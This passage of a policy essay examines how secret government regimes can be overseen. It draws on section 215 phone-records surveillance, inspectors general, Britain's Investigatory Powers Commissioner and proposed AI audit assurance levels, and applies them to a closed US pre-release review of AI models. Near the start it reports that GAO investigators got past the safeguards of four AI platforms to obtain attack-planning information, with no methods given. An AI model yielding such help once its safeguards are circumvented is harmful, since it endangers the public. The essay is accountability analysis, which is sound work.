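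Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), can also test public models without seeing the regulator's files. In spring 2026, its investigators secretly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). They got past each platform's safeguards and obtained information useful for an attack in less than 12 hours per platform. The GAO withheld the methods and did not say which platform gave which answers. It agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to compare the platforms. The tests still gave the public a rough check on companies' claims about safeguards, but the GAO can't test models this way if no outsider can use them.

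An inspector general works inside a department but reports to Congress as well as to its head, and can normally read all of the department's records. Inspectors general publish many of their reports with sensitive passages removed. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The judges who approved the applications had seen only what the FBI gave them, but the inspector general compared the applications with the FBI's files.

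The independence of inspectors general depends on their superiors. The Secretary of Defense, whose department includes the NSA, can stop an inquiry by the department's inspector general on national-security grounds, but must explain the decision to Congress. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

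A judge in a freedom-of-information case can read the withheld records in private and order their release. The judge can publish the legal reasoning but not the secrets. This works only if somebody sues, and the person suing can't answer arguments based on documents they have never seen.

Judges can be effective when they have the whole record. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) describes Anthropic's successful challenge to the Department of War, which had designated the company a supply-chain risk. Judge Rita Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security. But she found that the government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. The memorandum relied on a claim, which the government later abandoned, that Anthropic had backdoor access to its models. She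 ruled that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them. Anthropic could sue because it knew about the penalty, but a company that officials quietly leave off a list of trusted partners may never find out.

Employees may notice problems that a reviewer wouldn't know to ask about. Under a 1998 law, American intelligence staff can take an urgent concern to an inspector general and then to the intelligence committees, but not to the press if it involves classified information. Officials who handle a complaint can obstruct it. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld from Congress a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, although the inspector general had judged it credible and urgent. The committees learned that the complaint existed because the inspector general told them, and Trump dismissed the inspector general the following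 year.

Staff at the American AI testing centre may not feel safe raising concerns openly either. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November 2026 that the government had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The two former officials spoke anonymously to avoid repercussions for people who still work there.

### How a secret reading of section 215 survived

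American surveillance law is a good test of these substitutes for public disclosure, because a court, an inspector general and four congressional committees all knew about the same secret programme.

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to order businesses to hand over records. The court meets in secret and at that time normally heard only the government. From 2006 the records had to be relevant to an authorised investigation. In May of that year the court accepted that the phone records of millions of people whom nobody suspected of anything could be relevant. The government had argued that terrorists' calls were somewhere among them and that the NSA needed the whole collection to find them. Phone companies then sent the NSA daily records of the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not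 what people said.

More than a dozen judges renewed the orders, usually for about 90 days at a time. None wrote a full opinion explaining why the programme fitted the statute until August 2013. No phone company challenged an order in those years.

The court did deal with one serious failure. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been comparing incoming records with a list of nearly 18,000 phone numbers, of which only about 1,900 met the court's standard of suspicion. Judge Reggie Walton found that the court's safeguards had never worked properly, and for several months he made the NSA seek approval for individual searches. But the violations had lasted almost three years, and the court learned of them only because the government reported them.

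The intelligence and judiciary committees received briefings on the programme. Before Congress renewed section 215 in 2010 and 2011, the Justice Department also prepared classified summaries that other members could read in a secure room. In 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not tell other representatives about this offer, and many therefore voted without knowing how the government was using the law.

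Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, thought the secret interpretation was wrong, but secrecy rules prevented him from describing it. In May 2011 he could only warn the Senate that Americans would be "stunned" when they learned of it. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was false but could not publicly correct it.

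The *New York Times* sued for a classified report to Congress on the government's use of section 215. In May 2012 Judge William Pauley read the report in private and allowed the government to withhold it.

The programme became public on 5 June 2013, when the *Guardian* published an order to the phone company Verizon. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked the order. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it could now show that the government was collecting its records. It sued and lost before Judge Pauley, but won on appeal in the Second Circuit in May 2015. In *ACLU v. Clapper*, the court held that Congress had not authorised the programme, because "relevant" could not cover every record that might become useful one day. The court did not decide whether the programme was constitutional.

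The government had argued that Congress approved the secret interpretation when it renewed the law. The judges rejected this argument because neither the public nor Congress as a whole had been able to debate the interpretation. By the time they ruled, it had stood for almost nine years, seven of them in secret.

This failure is hard to blame on a lack of access, since the judges and committees could read about the programme. But the court heard no opposing lawyer, and legislators who disagreed couldn't tell voters why. A lawful complaint by Snowden would probably have achieved little, because the people who received it would already have known about the programme. A leak is a poor substitute for oversight, though. Snowden also took many documents about foreign intelligence that had nothing to do with Americans' phone records, and journalists and a single contractor decided which were safe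 to publish.

### Public opinions and outside advocates

In June 2015 the USA FREEDOM Act ended bulk collection under section 215. It also requires the government to publish, as far as practicable, any opinion in which the surveillance court significantly interprets the law. If even a redacted opinion would reveal too much, the government must publish a summary. The court must keep a list of at least five outside advocates who can see classified material, and must normally appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal issue.

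These reforms have had some effect. In October 2018, after hearing from outside advocates, the court ruled that the FBI's procedures for searching another surveillance database were unlawful. The government lost its appeal and published the rulings a year later. But advocates would probably not have caught the errors in the Carter Page applications, because the FBI had left out facts, and a lawyer who sees only what the judge sees can't tell what is missing.

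The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes and reports publicly, did examine the facts. In January 2014 it found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to an investigation's outcome. It also concluded, by three votes to two, that the programme lacked a proper legal basis. The report came after the leak, partly because the board had no full-time chairman until May 2013. Vacancies hampered the board again in January 2025, when President Trump removed three of its members, leaving too few for a quorum.

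### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The legal basis is the part of the American pre-release review of AI models that most resembles section 215. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

Publishing the legal reasoning would not expose mistakes in the tests. An opinion could soundly explain why a model that failed a biology test must stay off the market, even if the test was badly designed. An AI regulator therefore needs a reviewer who can examine transcripts and repeat tests, as well as an outside lawyer.

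Once a developer releases a model, independent researchers can test it and may find a danger the regulator missed, a check that outsiders lacked with the phone records. They can't test a model used only inside the company, and they now have fewer official results to compare with their own. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relays a report that the administration told the American testing centre to stop publishing its assessments of leading models.

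The phone-records orders were compulsory and involved millions of people who had done nothing to invite them, whereas the AI framework is officially voluntary. The surveillance programme went too far, so someone whose records the government had collected could sue. If an AI regulator does too little, there may be nobody who can sue until a disaster happens. American courts also generally presume, since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), that they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. A closed AI regime therefore needs a reviewer who looks for inaction without waiting for a complaint.

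### Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner

Britain has a reviewer of this kind for surveillance. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 created the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who must be a serving or former senior judge. The Prime Minister appoints the Commissioner for three years, and dismissal normally requires a vote in both Houses of Parliament. The Commissioner and other judges approve the most intrusive warrants after a minister has signed them. Inspectors check how the intelligence services, police and other bodies used their powers, and officials must give them the information they need. People can also bring information to the Commissioner without breaching a duty of confidence.

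The Commissioner reports every year to the Prime Minister, who must publish the report and present it to Parliament. The Prime Minister can remove passages, for example to protect national security, but must consult the Commissioner first and state that something has been removed. The published reports give the number of warrants that the judges approved and refused, and describe errors and inspection findings at named agencies. They can disclose that MI5 broke its rules without identifying the people it was watching.

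The arrangement is useful but has serious limits. In February 2019 MI5 told the Commissioner, Sir Adrian Fulford, that it might not be controlling the copying and deletion of intercepted data properly. He sent inspectors, concluded that MI5 had been handling data unlawfully and imposed extra checks on its warrants. The Home Secretary told Parliament in May. But people inside MI5 had known about the risks for years, and judges had relied on false assurances when approving warrants. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that MI5 had held data unlawfully since late 2014.

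An AI commissioner could publish how many models the regulator reviewed, how many crossed the threshold, how often managers overruled technical staff and how long warnings went unanswered. The AI commissioner should have no part in approving models, unlike the British Commissioner, whose office both approves warrants and inspects their use. Otherwise, an inspection might expose the AI commissioner's own mistake.

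### Four levels of AI audit

A regulator or commissioner could get technical help from private auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how thoroughly an auditor has checked a developer. They also give very rough cost estimates.

| Level | Access | What the auditor might establish | What the auditor could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Outside access to several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off, plus a few internal documents, over weeks or a few months | Standard tests found no serious help with new cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
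| AAL-2, moderate | Some access to the system's internal workings, samples of logs, incident records, unredacted safety arguments and staff interviews, over months | The company ran its tests as it claimed and followed its release rules | Hidden training runs; problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | All models and training data, any process or decision, and continuous monitoring, over several years | The company has not concealed a major training run | Very sophisticated deception, or compromised monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
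| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, inspection of hardware and weights, and short-notice visits by several teams | The company is keeping to agreed limits even if it is trying hard to cheat | Evasion techniques unknown to the people who designed the checks | Several million dollars a year |

The paper treats AAL-1 as the minimum for any frontier developer and recommends that the companies with the most capable models reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026, it suggested that AAL-3 might be feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 later that year, but only with large investments. AAL-4 is meant for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

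If an audit's assurance level is published, readers can learn how far the auditor had to trust the company without seeing the evidence. "No serious problem found" means much less after three weeks of outside testing than after two years with access to every model. The level describes the audit rather than the company's safety, so an AAL-3 audit could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. A developer that advertised its level without the audit's conclusion would mislead its customers.

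The regulator should also publish what the audit covered. A company may have one well-controlled public model and a riskier one in internal use, so a favourable audit of the first would reveal little about the second. A sound conclusion can also become outdated when the developer gives the model a new tool or relaxes a filter. For the invented file on Model M, a short public notice might read:

> This AAL-2 audit covered Model M, including internal use, from September to November 2026. The auditor reproduced nine of ten sampled tests and does not support the developer's rating of moderate risk. This conclusion expires when the developer changes the biology filter, or on 1 June 2027.

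If the regulator had accepted the moderate rating, legislators could now ask why, even though they had seen none of the transcripts. The audit covers the developer, but publishing it alongside the regulator's decision also exposes the regulator to criticism.

Current practice falls well short of the higher levels. When METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face attack, they couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Charnock and colleagues add that the investigators had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The paper recommends that a developer give embedded evaluators whatever they request unless it can state a specific reason for refusing. Evaluators would take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board and, as the practice matures, to the government. OpenAI has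 since announced that it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluators, according to thezvi's AI newsletter, *AI #197*.

### When the developer pays the auditor

An auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to please the company paying it. Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's accounts shortly before Enron collapsed in 2001, while earning more from Enron for other services than for the audit.

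A field experiment suggests that auditors can report much more accurately when the companies they audit don't pay them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) studied 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

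The experiment changed several things at once, so payment alone may not explain the result. It is also easier to recheck chimney smoke than an auditor's opinion of a company's safety culture. Still, the experiment is good evidence that the objection applies to a particular way of hiring auditors, which a regulator can change.

Brundage and colleagues would require payment from someone other than the developer only at AAL-3 and above. At AAL-2 they rely on published terms, limits on an auditor's dependence on individual clients, and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers. They also want a body that can withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation. Separating payment from the developer at AAL-2 too would be safer. Governments could charge developers a fee, pool the money and assign the auditors. A $1 million audit would cost at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company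 that California classes as a large developer.

An auditor chosen by the regulator could become reluctant to criticise it, so the legislature or its audit office should choose the auditor when the regulator's own work is being examined. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office might choose the auditor, but it can't sue for records on activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence. Congress might therefore have to give the office clearer access to the NSA's tests.

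### A checklist for a closed regime

Someone who can't read the file can still check the regime for five protections. The scores below are for the American pre-release review, based on what was public at the start of December 2026. Each protection gets one point if it is in place and half a point if it is partly in place.

| Protection | What to look for | The American review | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
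| Public criteria | Rules that explain what triggers action, who decides and what may follow | The order tells agencies to set a threshold for cyber capabilities and names the NSA director as the person who decides. The threshold itself, the framework and the criteria for choosing trusted partners are unpublished. | ½ |
| Log of refusals | A public list of what the regulator withholds, with reasons and dates | An index describes 30 withheld records, but the government produced it only after a lawsuit. | ½ |
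| Outside reader with full access | An independent person who can read everything and must report publicly | The order names nobody. Committees and inspectors general have general powers, but the order does not require a public report from any of them. | 0 |
| Right of appeal | A way for developers, excluded companies and people seeking records to challenge a decision before someone else | People seeking records can sue under FOIA. There is no published way to contest a model's designation or exclusion from the trusted partners. | ½ |
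| Expiry date | A date when secrecy ends unless someone gives new reasons to extend it | The order sets none. Ordinary classification rules require an end date or event for classified records, but this can be many years away. | 0 |

The total is 1½ out of 5. The unpublished framework may contain an appeal procedure or a review date. If so, publishing it would raise the score. But under section 5(c), the White House order gives nobody a right they could enforce against the government in court. A company challenging this review would have to rely on the Constitution and existing statutes, as Anthropic did when it won against the Department of War.

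Of the five protections, an outside reader would add the most, because only someone with the whole file can find a flawed test or an unanswered warning. The log of refusals is the easiest to provide. The index that Bot Mutiny summarised shows that the government can describe records without revealing their contents, and it could publish such a list every few months without waiting for a lawsuit. It could add how many models it had reviewed and how many companies it had turned down as partners, using ranges where an exact figure would identify someone.

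An executive order could create all of this, but a later order could revoke it. The five senators who wrote in August asked for a framework in statute. A statute could protect the reader from dismissal and set the dates.
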